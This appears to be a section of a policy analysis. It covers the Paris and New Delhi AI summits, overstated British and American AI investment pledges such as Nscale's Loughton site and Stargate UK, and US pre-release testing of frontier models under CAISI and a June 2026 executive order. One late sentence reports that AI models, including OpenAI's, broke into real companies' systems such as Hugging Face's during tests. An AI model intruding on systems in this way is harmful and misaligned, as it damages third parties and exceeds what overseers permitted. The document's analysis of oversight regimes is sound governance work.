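Companies made no new joint promise on safety in Paris, and the governments' final declaration contained no substantial safety commitments. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists open AI models among its priorities but does not oblige any company to open a model. Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration.

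The Seoul frameworks were due the week of the Paris summit. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes participants hurriedly arranging presentations of the frameworks in hotels around the city because the official programme had so little room for discussion of risk. Many companies had at least partly met the governments' deadline, but the host did not feature the results on the main stage.

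The €109 billion is harder to trace because it combines projects by many private investors, and large data centres take years to build. To check the figure, an outsider would need a list of the projects, with the amount and completion date for each.

### New Delhi: larger sums and narrower promises

At the New Delhi summit, 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, adopted a non-binding declaration. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced two voluntary commitments by leading AI companies and Indian firms such as Sarvam and Soket. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported that companies would publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, to help governments understand AI's effects on jobs and skills. The companies also agreed to better test their models in languages and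 cultures that the industry has neglected.

The testing promise is useful because safeguards that work in English can fail in other languages. It also covers a less visible condition, in which the Indian government had an obvious interest. But neither commitment sets a level of risk at which a company must stop. The promise on usage data was easy for Anthropic and OpenAI to make because both had already published such studies in 2025. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Nolan it was a good sign that there were any commitments. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that many risks delegates had discussed in the corridors, from child safety to loss of control over AI, were missing from the official outcome.

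Vaishnaw said that India could expect more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. Nolan thought Indian conglomerates probably accounted for much of this. Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035. If they spend at an even rate, these two pledges will bring in only about $50 billion over the minister's two-year period. The rest must come from other sources, or his total must include money due much later.

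Foreign companies' figures need similar care. Microsoft said it was on course to invest $50 billion by 2030, but that figure covered the whole Global South, and the company had already committed $17.5 billion to India the year before. Some smaller announcements were more definite than the $200 billion figure because they named a buyer or seller whom a reporter could call. The investment firm Blackstone led a $600 million investment in Neysa, an Indian cloud company, and OpenAI agreed to become the first customer of a new data centre business.

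### Why investment replaced safety

The summit format may partly explain why some pledges lacked detail. A summit lasts a few days and its host wants something to announce at the end, which favours sums of money and signatures over detailed terms. But Seoul produced the most detailed safety promise of the three summits, and its organisers used the format well by making the next meeting the deadline.

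A new administration in Washington explains only part of the shift. President Donald Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, and his government had little interest in international safety rules. In New Delhi, his adviser Michael Kratsios rejected centralised oversight of AI and encouraged other countries to build on American technology. Britain also changed direction. It refused to sign in Paris and soon afterwards renamed its AI Safety Institute, decisions that Rachovitsa links in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*. But France had chosen its theme while Joe Biden was still president. France and India wanted investment and a larger role in an industry that American and Chinese companies dominate, which are reasonable aims whether or not they win votes.

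Companies' declining willingness to make commitments is a more plausible explanation for New Delhi than for Paris. More than half of the frameworks appeared in 2025, so companies were still making safety promises around the time of the Paris summit. By February 2026, several companies had loosened their frameworks, and Anthropic was about to do the same. A government that asked that month for a firm commitment to pause would probably have heard the argument about competitors. There is no public record of whether any government asked for one.

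Paris offers better evidence on legibility bias because the companies had already done the work. The host could have read out a list of who had published and who hadn't, with almost no burden on companies that had met the deadline. Lack of staff doesn't explain the omission well, since a small non-profit graded all 16 companies within days. A government that cared more about growth might also have skipped this, and France may not have wanted to draw attention to Mistral. Whatever the reason, nobody backed the less visible half of the Seoul bargain once the hosts changed.

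Shortly before the Paris summit, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) had warned of this problem, noting that the first hosts knew a lot about AI safety and that later ones might not. It proposed that the previous, current and next hosts plan the agenda together, and that smaller meetings between summits track earlier promises. Under that arrangement, South Korea would have helped set the agenda for the Paris summit, which fell in the week South Korea's own deadline expired.

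## AI investment announcements in Britain and the United States

Britain's investment totals are easier to break down than those from the Paris and New Delhi summits, because the British government published most of the individual sums and some of the companies named a site, a number of chips and an opening date.

### How the British totals grew

The Labour government elected in July 2024 held an investment summit that October. It announced £6.3 billion from four American companies in *Tech Secretary welcomes foreign investment in UK data centres* (2024). CloudHQ's £1.9 billion was for a campus in Oxfordshire that already had planning permission. CyrusOne planned to expand its British investment to £2.5 billion, a total that may include money it had already spent. ServiceNow's £1.15 billion covered five years and included office space. The remaining £750 million was from CoreWeave, which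 rents out AI chips.

The government added these sums to earlier promises, mainly £10 billion from the investment firm Blackstone and £8 billion from Amazon, and put total investment in data centres since the election at more than £25 billion.

On 13 January 2025, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, published a plan for AI, and the government announced another £14 billion of investment. *Prime Minister sets out blueprint to turbocharge AI* (2025) attributes the money to three companies. Vantage, a data centre developer, planned to invest more than £12 billion, and the British start-up Nscale promised $2.5 billion (about £2 billion). Kyndryl promised up to 1,000 jobs in Liverpool, but the release gives no investment figure for it. The government also described the earlier £25 billion as AI investment announced at the October summit, although companies had announced most of it before the summit.

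Two days later, the government disclosed in a note at the end of *UK AI sector attracts £200 million a day in private investment* (2025) that some of Vantage's investment still depended on planning permission and connection dates. The note also helps to explain the 13,250 jobs the government had announced with the £14 billion. More than 10,000 were construction jobs that Vantage expected to support over the next decade, and another 500 were for construction at Nscale's site. That leaves about 2,750 lasting jobs, even if Kyndryl creates all of its 1,000.

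The headline figure of £200 million a day comes from dividing £39 billion (the £25 billion plus the £14 billion) by the 194 days since the government took office. Some of the £39 billion was due over five years or more, so the daily rate measures how fast companies were making promises. The government nevertheless wrote that the money had been "funnelled into" the AI sector. At that rate Britain would receive £73 billion a year, more than six times the £11.2 billion that the new official count gives for digital infrastructure in 2025, although the two figures don't cover quite the same things and spending usually follows a promise by years.

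The biggest total came in September 2025, during President Donald Trump's state visit. The UK government's release *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery* puts American technology companies' combined commitments at £31 billion. The sums in the release add up to slightly more.

| Company | Sum | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | £22 billion | AI infrastructure and ongoing operations, over four years |
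| Google | £5 billion | Two years of capital spending, research and engineering, including Google DeepMind |
| CoreWeave | £1.5 billion | Data centre capacity and operations |
| Salesforce | £1.4 billion | Its British business until 2030 |
| AI Pathfinder | Over £1 billion | Computing capacity, starting in Northamptonshire |
| BlackRock | £500 million | Data centres for businesses |
| Scale AI | £39 million | A larger European headquarters, over two years |

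Microsoft accounts for about 70% of the £31 billion total. According to AFP's *US tech deals alongside Trump's UK visit* (2025), only half of Microsoft's money was for cloud computing and AI, so roughly £11 billion was for something else. Microsoft already had 6,000 employees in Britain, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters there. Both companies would have spent a good deal in the country without a state visit, and the release doesn't separate that spending from the increase. AI Pathfinder is based in the UK, according to the same release, so it isn't an American company.

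The British government wrote that the £31 billion had been "injected into the UK today", although most of the promises ran for two to five years.

### CoreWeave's £1 billion

In May 2024, under the previous Conservative government, CoreWeave (2024) announced a £1 billion investment, a European headquarters in London and plans to open two British data centres that year. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said the money would "bring two new data centres to our shores".

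CoreWeave met its deadline. Its Nvidia chips went live in Crawley in October 2024 and in London's Docklands that December, as CoreWeave (2025) reported the following month. The chips are in buildings on campuses run by two other companies, Digital Realty and Global Switch. A customer who wants computing power in Britain may not care who owns the buildings, and people in the industry often use "data centre" for a company's equipment inside a shared building. But Donelan's audience more likely pictured two new buildings.

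In March 2026, an MP asked how many new data centres CoreWeave's investment had produced. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave no number in his written answer, *CoreWeave* (2026), which lists the London office, new jobs, and computing equipment "across two data centres". When asked whether the money was for construction, equipment or rent, Narayan replied that the government doesn't publish commercially sensitive details of how companies structure their investments. An outsider can therefore check whether the chips arrived on time, but not whether they cost close to £1 billion.

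CoreWeave's later totals are also hard to reconcile. It promised £1 billion in May 2024, a further £750 million that October and £1.5 billion in September 2025. These add up to £3.25 billion, but CoreWeave (2025) gave its total as £2.5 billion. The £1.5 billion may include the £750 million, which would explain the difference. If so, the government counted the £750 million twice, in its October 2024 total and in the £31 billion.

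Politicians from both main parties claimed some credit. Rishi Sunak cited the investment as a sign that his plan was working. Eight months later, Labour's chancellor, Rachel Reeves, welcomed the finished sites as a vote of confidence. Mayhew's point about dams applies here because voters had no way to tell whether either government had made a difference.

### Nscale's data centre in Loughton

Nscale's promise was much more detailed. In January, Nscale (2025) announced that it had confirmed its first British data centre "with the purchase of a site in Loughton", Essex. The site would open in the last quarter of 2026 and could hold up to 45,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Nscale said it could support 50 megawatts of computing, with room to grow to 90.

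The government went further. It announced that Nscale had "signed a contract" to build the country's largest sovereign AI data centre there by 2026, and two days later that the company had "put pen to paper". Neither release named the other party to the contract, and Nscale's own announcement mentioned a purchase but no building contract. ("Sovereign" here means that British data would stay under British control.)

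By September 2025 the plan had changed. Microsoft would use the site for its cloud service, Azure, and Nscale (2025) now expected 23,040 chips in the first quarter of 2027. This was about half the earlier maximum, and the date was at least a few months later than previously planned. However, the chips were a newer type, the GB300, and 23,040 was only the initial number.

In March 2026, Guardian reporter Aisha Down visited the site and found a working scaffolding yard. She saw no sign that construction had begun. Land records still listed another company as the owner, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's investigation.

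When the Guardian put its findings to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the department acknowledged that no contract was in place for the £1.9 billion ($2.5 billion) investment, despite the press release. It also said it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments". Capacity's *UK AI data centre investments* (2026) reported that the department rejected the label "phantom investments" for the deals and replied that the AI sector had attracted more than £100 billion of private investment since the government took office.

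MPs followed up with written questions. When one asked whether Nscale had signed a formal contract for Loughton, Narayan answered in *Nscale* (2026) that this was for the lead private investor to confirm. He gave the same reply when asked what checks the department had made before announcing Nscale's $2.5 billion. The government had announced a contract in January 2025, but 14 months later it treated the contract's existence as a matter for the company.

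Other MPs asked what proportion of the £100 billion companies were contractually committed to spend, how much of it would be spent in Britain, and whether the department audited the figures in its press releases. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan gave no proportion and said that £100 billion was the amount companies had "pledged to invest". He answered the other questions with the same text. The written answers were more accurate than the department's earlier statement to the Guardian that Britain had *attracted* this investment, but they were much less likely to reach the public. In the House of Lords, a member asked what processes the government used to verify investment claims. Lloyd (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, named none, but noted that most of the large projects had press releases on the government's website.

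In October 2026, Microsoft pulled out of Nscale's planned AI data centre in Loughton, Essex, leaving the site without its only publicly announced customer (EconoTimes, *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale's Planned Essex AI Data Center*, 2026). The site could not get enough electricity from the grid until the 2030s (Ingham, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, 2026). That would be a good reason to leave, but Microsoft did not publicly confirm it. A spokesperson said that the decision "concerns a single site" and that Microsoft remained committed to its partnership with Nscale (Williams, *Data center, Microsoft abandons the Nscale project*, 2026). Nscale said that it still intended to build and was looking for other sources of power.

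It isn't clear when Nscale or the government learned about the electricity problem, and grid connection dates can slip after a company has planned in good faith. But power is one of the first things a data centre needs, and the government had publicised an opening date in late 2026 without disclosing any uncertainty about Loughton's power supply.

### Stargate UK

Nscale was also a partner in Stargate UK, which the government presented as a "major deal" during the same state visit. It was named after Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. Stargate UK would supply OpenAI's technology from several sites, including Cobalt Park, which is near Newcastle in a new AI Growth Zone.

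Nscale announced that OpenAI would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in the first quarter of 2026, with the potential to reach 31,000 over time. "Offtake" means agreeing to buy what a facility produces, in this case computing power, so OpenAI had promised only to consider becoming a customer. Nscale gave no date for reaching 31,000 chips.

The larger figure still found its way into a headline number. Nscale described its overall commitment as up to 58,640 chips in Britain, which is the sum of three parts:

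23,040 (Loughton) + 31,000 (Stargate UK) + 4,600 (a separate project with Nvidia) = 58,640

More than half of the total depended on a purchase that OpenAI had only agreed to explore. The government rounded up the total to 60,000. The qualifier "up to" made both figures defensible, but readers couldn't tell from it how little OpenAI had promised.

OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026. It blamed unsettled AI and copyright rules and the cost of industrial electricity, which The Next Web puts at roughly four times the American level. A spokesperson said the company would continue to explore the project and could proceed when regulation and energy costs allowed long-term investment. At Cobalt Park, nobody had applied for planning permission or started building. In July the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before the announcement.

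The pause and Microsoft's later withdrawal from Loughton together affect 54,040 of the 58,640 chips. Nscale could still find other customers, and in July a smaller project was going ahead at three existing sites owned by the telecoms company BT, with up to 14 megawatts of capacity. Nscale was also investing €695 million in Portugal to supply Microsoft with 66,000 chips. It evidently had money and a willing customer, which supports the companies' explanation that British power and planning were the problem.

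The government responded to the pause by saying that investment decisions are a matter for private companies. In *AI Growth Zones* (2026), Narayan added that the government was still working with OpenAI to increase Britain's computing capacity. When asked whether Nscale would still invest in the North East zone, he said that discussions with individual companies were commercially sensitive.

### How a correct sum can mislead

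An investment total can mislead even if every company tells the truth. In a hypothetical example, a data centre company announces a £1 billion project in Britain over five years, and a software company says it will spend £600 million over the same period to rent the project's computing power. A minister who adds the two and announces £1.6 billion has counted some of the same computing power twice, once when it is built and again when it is rented.

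| Step | Amount left |
|---|---|
| Announced total | £1,600 million |
| Remove the rent, which pays for the same computing power | £1,000 million |
| Remove work the company had already ordered before the announcement | £800 million |
| Remove imported chips | £300 million |
| Divide by five years | £60 million a year |

The first subtraction is for double counting, and the government's running total may include the Loughton project twice. The £14 billion in January 2025 included $2.5 billion from Nscale, which covered Loughton, and Microsoft's £22 billion that September also covered the supercomputer there. The project was counted twice if part of Microsoft's money was going to pay Nscale for using the site, but the companies haven't published enough detail to settle this. The government did avoid another double count by leaving Nvidia's chips out of the £31 billion, since data centre companies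 buy many of those chips with money already in the total. RUSI's *A Big, Beautiful US Investment Boost for the UK Tech Sector*, by contrast, lists £11 billion from Nvidia alongside Microsoft's £22 billion.

An assessment of whether the government achieved anything should exclude work that was already under way. CloudHQ's Oxfordshire campus had planning permission before the October 2024 summit, and Google's £5 billion announcement coincided with the opening of a data centre in Hertfordshire, which Google must have started building long before. Both investments are real, but the announcements don't show that ministers caused them.

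Chips are a large part of the cost of an AI data centre, and Britain imports them. National accounts count an imported chip as investment and then subtract it as an import, so buying one adds nothing directly to GDP. British companies may still benefit later from having computing power nearby. Installing chips in an existing building, as CoreWeave did, also involves less construction than readers might expect from the word "investment".

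Only £300 million of the £1.6 billion is money spent in Britain because of the government. That doesn't make the total false, but a voter who assumes all of it is such spending will overestimate the amount by a factor of more than five.

### The American totals

The White House keeps a public list of investments that it credits to President Trump. The list covers every industry and totaled $8.8 trillion in October 2025. CNN reviewed it that month and found that it included vague pledges, as well as promises about trade between countries, which isn't investment in the United States. Trump was claiming about twice that amount in speeches at the time. The British government's totals were modest and fairly well documented by comparison.

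Trump announced Stargate, the best-known of these AI investments, at the White House on 21 January 2025 with the heads of OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle. The partners intended to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion "immediately". Construction had begun at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, in 2024, before Trump returned to office.

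Unlike Stargate UK, the American project soon had computers running. By September 2025, OpenAI was using the first part of the Abilene campus, and the partners had chosen enough other sites to bring planned capacity to nearly 7 of the intended 10 gigawatts. They valued these plans at more than $400 billion over three years. Most of that capacity had not yet been built, and by March 2026 Oracle and OpenAI had abandoned an expansion in Texas, according to a headline in *Capacity*. The project's four-year period ends in January 2029, so it is too early to call the $500 billion plan a failure. Site selection is a poor measure of progress, since the Loughton and Cobalt Park projects also had sites.

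The difference between the American and British Stargate projects counts against a purely political explanation of why such projects succeed or fail. Both had a president or prime minister at the launch and a large headline figure, but the American project already had a building under construction and much cheaper electricity.

### Did governments attach or trade away safety conditions?

No public evidence shows that either government made these investments conditional on testing access, incident reporting or an audit right, or that either gave up such a condition to get an investment.

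The conditions that *Data Centres* (Narayan, 2026) mentions for Britain are the ordinary environmental and planning rules. The agreement signed during the state visit includes cooperation between the two governments on the science of AI security, with no new duty for companies. The separate memoranda with AI companies don't link their testing clauses to any sum of money.

A safety condition would have made little sense for several of the investors. Vantage and BlackRock don't develop frontier models, and neither CoreWeave nor Nscale had an unreleased model of the kind that UK AISI was set up to test. Google and OpenAI had such models, and both wanted something from Britain. OpenAI's complaints about electricity and copyright suggest that the government had some bargaining power, if it could help with either. But a company that can build in Portugal or Texas may leave if the terms are too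 demanding, and Britain would have been asking for safety access as a condition of a project that it wanted more than OpenAI did.

RUSI warned at the time that courting American technology companies could weaken Britain's power to regulate them. This is a reasonable concern for the future, because a government that has publicised a £22 billion investment will be reluctant to upset the investor, but it isn't evidence that Britain traded regulatory concessions for investment in September 2025. The Trump administration had criticised European online safety laws and digital taxes, including Britain's, but these weren't part of the discussions over the pact.

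### What journalists could check

Supporters of investment announcements have a good answer to the charge of empty publicity. They can argue that visible promises are the ones a democracy can enforce, and that governments are right to prefer them. The Guardian could expose Loughton's problems because Nscale had named a town, a number of chips and a date, which a reporter could check by going there. MPs who wanted to know in 2024 which models the AI Safety Institute had tested had no site to visit, and if a company gave testers one day instead of ten, there would be no physical evidence of it.

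The argument works for individual projects but not for the totals. The government's announcement tied only one part of Microsoft's £22 billion, the Loughton supercomputer, to a particular new site, so nobody can check most of the rest by visiting it. CoreWeave's two sites are easy to confirm, but the £1 billion isn't. Nscale supplied most of the precise details that helped the Guardian, and the government's contribution was a contract that the government later couldn't confirm.

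Exposure also came late and doesn't seem to have changed the practice much. The Guardian visited fourteen months after the contract was announced. In June 2026, after the Stargate UK pause, the government announced new pledges at London Tech Week, including some from the chip designer AMD and the data centre company Nebius. The experiments on voter credit suggest why announcing pledges can still benefit a politician.

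The lack of follow-up on the pledges is stronger evidence of legibility bias than the lack of safety conditions. The department could have asked each company once a year whether it owned its site, had planning permission, had a date for grid power and had installed any chips. Companies would lose little by answering, much of the information is already public, and checking it doesn't require rare expertise in AI. A government that cared only about growth would also want the answers, because they would show which projects needed help. The government may have known more than it published, since Narayan said that officials engaged regularly with the sector to support construction, and it had created AI Growth Zones to speed up planning and power connections. But it kept publicly adding the pledges together while saying that it wasn't actively auditing them.

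## United States testing agreements and the June 2026 executive order

The strongest evidence against legibility bias comes from the United States, where the federal government didn't act as though it cared mostly about what voters could see. It has had permission to test unreleased AI models since 2024, and in 2026 it extended the arrangement while telling the public less about it. President Donald Trump signed the main order in private, and his officials didn't publish the rules they wrote under it.

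### Agreements with five companies

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same month Britain launched its own. On 29 August 2024, the American institute announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It would receive major new models from both companies before and after their public release, and would work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks (ANSI, *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements*, 2024). The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, 2024).

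On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, but the testing agreements survived. In June 2025, his administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (The Daily Signal, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). CAISI continued testing, and in September 2025 its parent agency, NIST, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made their systems more secure as a result of joint tests by CAISI and UK AISI (NIST, 2025).

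On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's plan for AI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the access in more detail than the British memoranda do. CAISI can test models before and after release, including in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards.

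By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. That total is hard to interpret because it seems to include tests of models that were already released, and the announcement doesn't list the models. But Claude Mythos was only about a month old, so most of the evaluations must have taken place earlier, when few voters were thinking about AI and cyberattacks.

The terms that determine how useful the access is are unpublished, including how many days CAISI gets with a model, whether it can inspect the model's internals, and what a company has to do if the results are bad. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the 2024 agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests and didn't cover every frontier company. Outsiders can't tell whether the renegotiation strengthened or weakened the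 terms.

Within a week, on 11 May, the link to the announcement of the new agreements stopped working, and it later led to CAISI's general website, Rozen (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained why.

### The cancelled ceremony

The White House began discussing a wider arrangement with companies shortly after Anthropic showed Mythos to a limited group of organisations in April, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). TechCentral.ie reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at new models.

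On 20 May, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an executive order the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly warned that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system in practice, slow American companies down and help China. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and didn't want to endanger America's lead.

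Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Their advice isn't public. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cites Politico and other reports for another explanation, that several chief executives couldn't come and would have sent junior colleagues to the photo opportunity. This probably wasn't the main obstacle, because 12 days later Trump signed a very similar order with no ceremony or livestream. If it was, dropping a testing arrangement over a photo opportunity would be a striking case of legibility bias.

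### Was the draft mandatory?

News reports disagree about what Trump rejected in May. Quartz (2026) reported that the draft would have required companies to show the government their models before release. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* likewise described a mandatory 90-day review that became a voluntary 30-day one. If these two reports are right, the White House gave up a great deal between May and June.

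The leaked draft, which Gizmodo published in full, contradicts them. It provides for a "voluntary framework" and rules out mandatory licensing in the same words as the signed order.

| | Draft of May 2026 | Order of 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Participation** | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| **Government access before trusted partners** | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| **Power to require a licence** | None | None |
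| **Who decides which models qualify** | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Director of the NSA |
| **Commerce Department's role** | Consultation with the director of NIST | Consultation with the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST |

BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, also compared the two texts and found only two notable differences, the length of access and the commerce secretary's role. Some companies had wanted the access period cut to 14 days. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war".

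Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that some people involved had pushed for mandatory testing, so there may have been an earlier draft that was stricter than the leaked text. But the version the companies' leaders were flying in to see was voluntary.

The shorter window was a concession to the companies, but it also had a practical justification. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent period in which companies released six models in three months, and question whether CAISI could have reviewed that many. At that rate, testers would have had about six models under review at any one time with a 90-day window, compared with about two with a 30-day window. CAISI's budget is only $10 million a year, so a long window might have created a backlog instead of better tests.

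### How the order works

Most of Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to defend government computers and to help companies find and repair security flaws. Section 3 deals with new models. A company with a model that may be very good at hacking could go through these steps:

1. The NSA, the Treasury and CISA, the agency that protects civilian networks, develop classified tests of hacking ability. These include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
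2. The company asks whether its model qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the White House's cyber and science officials and the head of CISA.
3. If the model qualifies, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it gives the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property apply.
4. The company and the government together choose the trusted partners, which might include banks or electricity companies. These partners can use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do.
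5. The company releases the model when it chooses. The order doesn't authorise officials to require a licence or their permission.

The words "up to" make 30 days a maximum, so a company could comply by giving the government one day. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, although many news reports said it ends at public release. If partners get the model two weeks before the public does, the government may have had it for more than six weeks by public release.

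The tests and the threshold concern only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify. CAISI's separate agreements could still cover it, since they aren't limited to cyberattacks.

The order also leaves open what happens if testers find a serious problem and the company disagrees. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that a company could apparently go ahead with the release, or that the 30 days could run out before testing finished. The order includes no new money for the work.

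Biden's 2023 order required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results, but not the models themselves. Under Trump's order, the government asks for the models so that officials can run their own tests, but companies may refuse. The law firm Crowell & Moring called Trump's order the furthest the federal government had yet gone into the AI market.

Refusing may also be riskier than the text suggests, because the government could restrict a company's sales under other laws. It restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June, before the classified tests existed, apparently because another company had warned of a loophole in the models' safeguards. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this limit to pressure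 from the administration.

### The August framework

Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and a White House official said they met the 1 August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. They did not plan to publish it, and companies outside the process would not see the details (Axios, 2026, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*).

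Some of the contents leaked the same day. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, which users can access through the developer but can't download. It applies only to those that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, models stay in high-security environments, fewer employees can use them, and detailed logs record who does.

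The rules on storage and logs are the kind of detail missing from most public commitments. They support the idea that secrecy can make a government's terms look weaker than they are. The vague definitions are evidence against it, because officials seem to have kept a good deal of discretion over which models to review.

Officials also encouraged companies to hand over models as close to release as possible. This helps testers examine what customers will get, since further training can change a model's abilities. It also leaves the company less time to fix a problem before its planned launch, when a delay costs the most.

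On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House still hadn't published the framework. By then, several AI models had broken into real companies' systems during tests, including Hugging Face's, which OpenAI's models attacked in July. In *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Forlini could not establish whether officials withheld the framework to protect national security, to avoid input from outside researchers and experts, or for some other reason.

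Smaller companies had a more practical complaint. Semafor pointed out that companies that hadn't attended the briefing would have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms. Early access is also commercially valuable to trusted partners, and Nolan (2026) reported that critics worried the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

### Who checks the NSA?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published on 9 October, criticised the order because the NSA's director helps to set the standard for a covered frontier model and then decides which models meet it. If the NSA designs a poor test, no qualified person outside the process is in a position to notice. The federation also objected that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

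It proposed that the Defense Department bring in assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. These non-profit centres do long-term research for government agencies. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the department, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government officials would still make the final decision. NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what they do.

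This is a sensible way to check classified work, because the assessors could see the evidence without publishing it. It would take time out of an already short review, though the federation considers that manageable. A bigger weakness is that the centres depend on the agencies whose work they would assess. They would be independent of OpenAI, but much less so of the Defense Department, which the NSA belongs to. A laboratory that wants its contract renewed may hesitate to report that the NSA's tests are poor. Publishing the partner criteria would be easier and would directly help companies that can't tell whether they qualify.

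### CAISI stops publishing

In June, a week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the report, some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. CAISI was expected to continue its tests internally.

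Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on 26 June in a letter asking Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, to let CAISI publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, and praised CAISI's reports on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Businesses could use those reports to decide which models to avoid. CAISI had also published comparisons of the abilities of Chinese and American models.

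A desire for credit does not easily explain why the government stopped publishing such reports. They supported Trump's message about leading China, and they concerned models that attackers could already download. More likely, departments were fighting for control, or officials applied a blanket rule without considering each kind of report.

Control of the centre has since moved closer to the White House. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump adopted "super intelligence" as his term for AI. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

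On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), attributes this to two anonymous former officials. The centre still wasn't publishing its research, although the last deadline in the June order had passed three months earlier. It also had no permanent director. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed out Collin Burns in April after four days because of ties to Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months.

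Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both are possible. A president can act on a warning faster than a standards agency can, but this president had cancelled a signing ceremony after a few phone calls. If the centre reports that a favoured company's model is dangerous, the public has no independent way to learn what happened next.

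### Why the government wanted access

Fear of cyberattacks is the most obvious explanation for the May agreements and the June order. The administration had spent a year criticising safety rules, and it changed course within weeks of Mythos. The order's only test is for hacking, which also fits this explanation. In the earlier example with made-up numbers, a scare could make a minister ask for a less visible condition by making voters more likely to notice it. A scare can also change how much officials themselves value the condition. An official who learns that a model can find thousands of unknown security flaws may want early access even if no voter hears about it.

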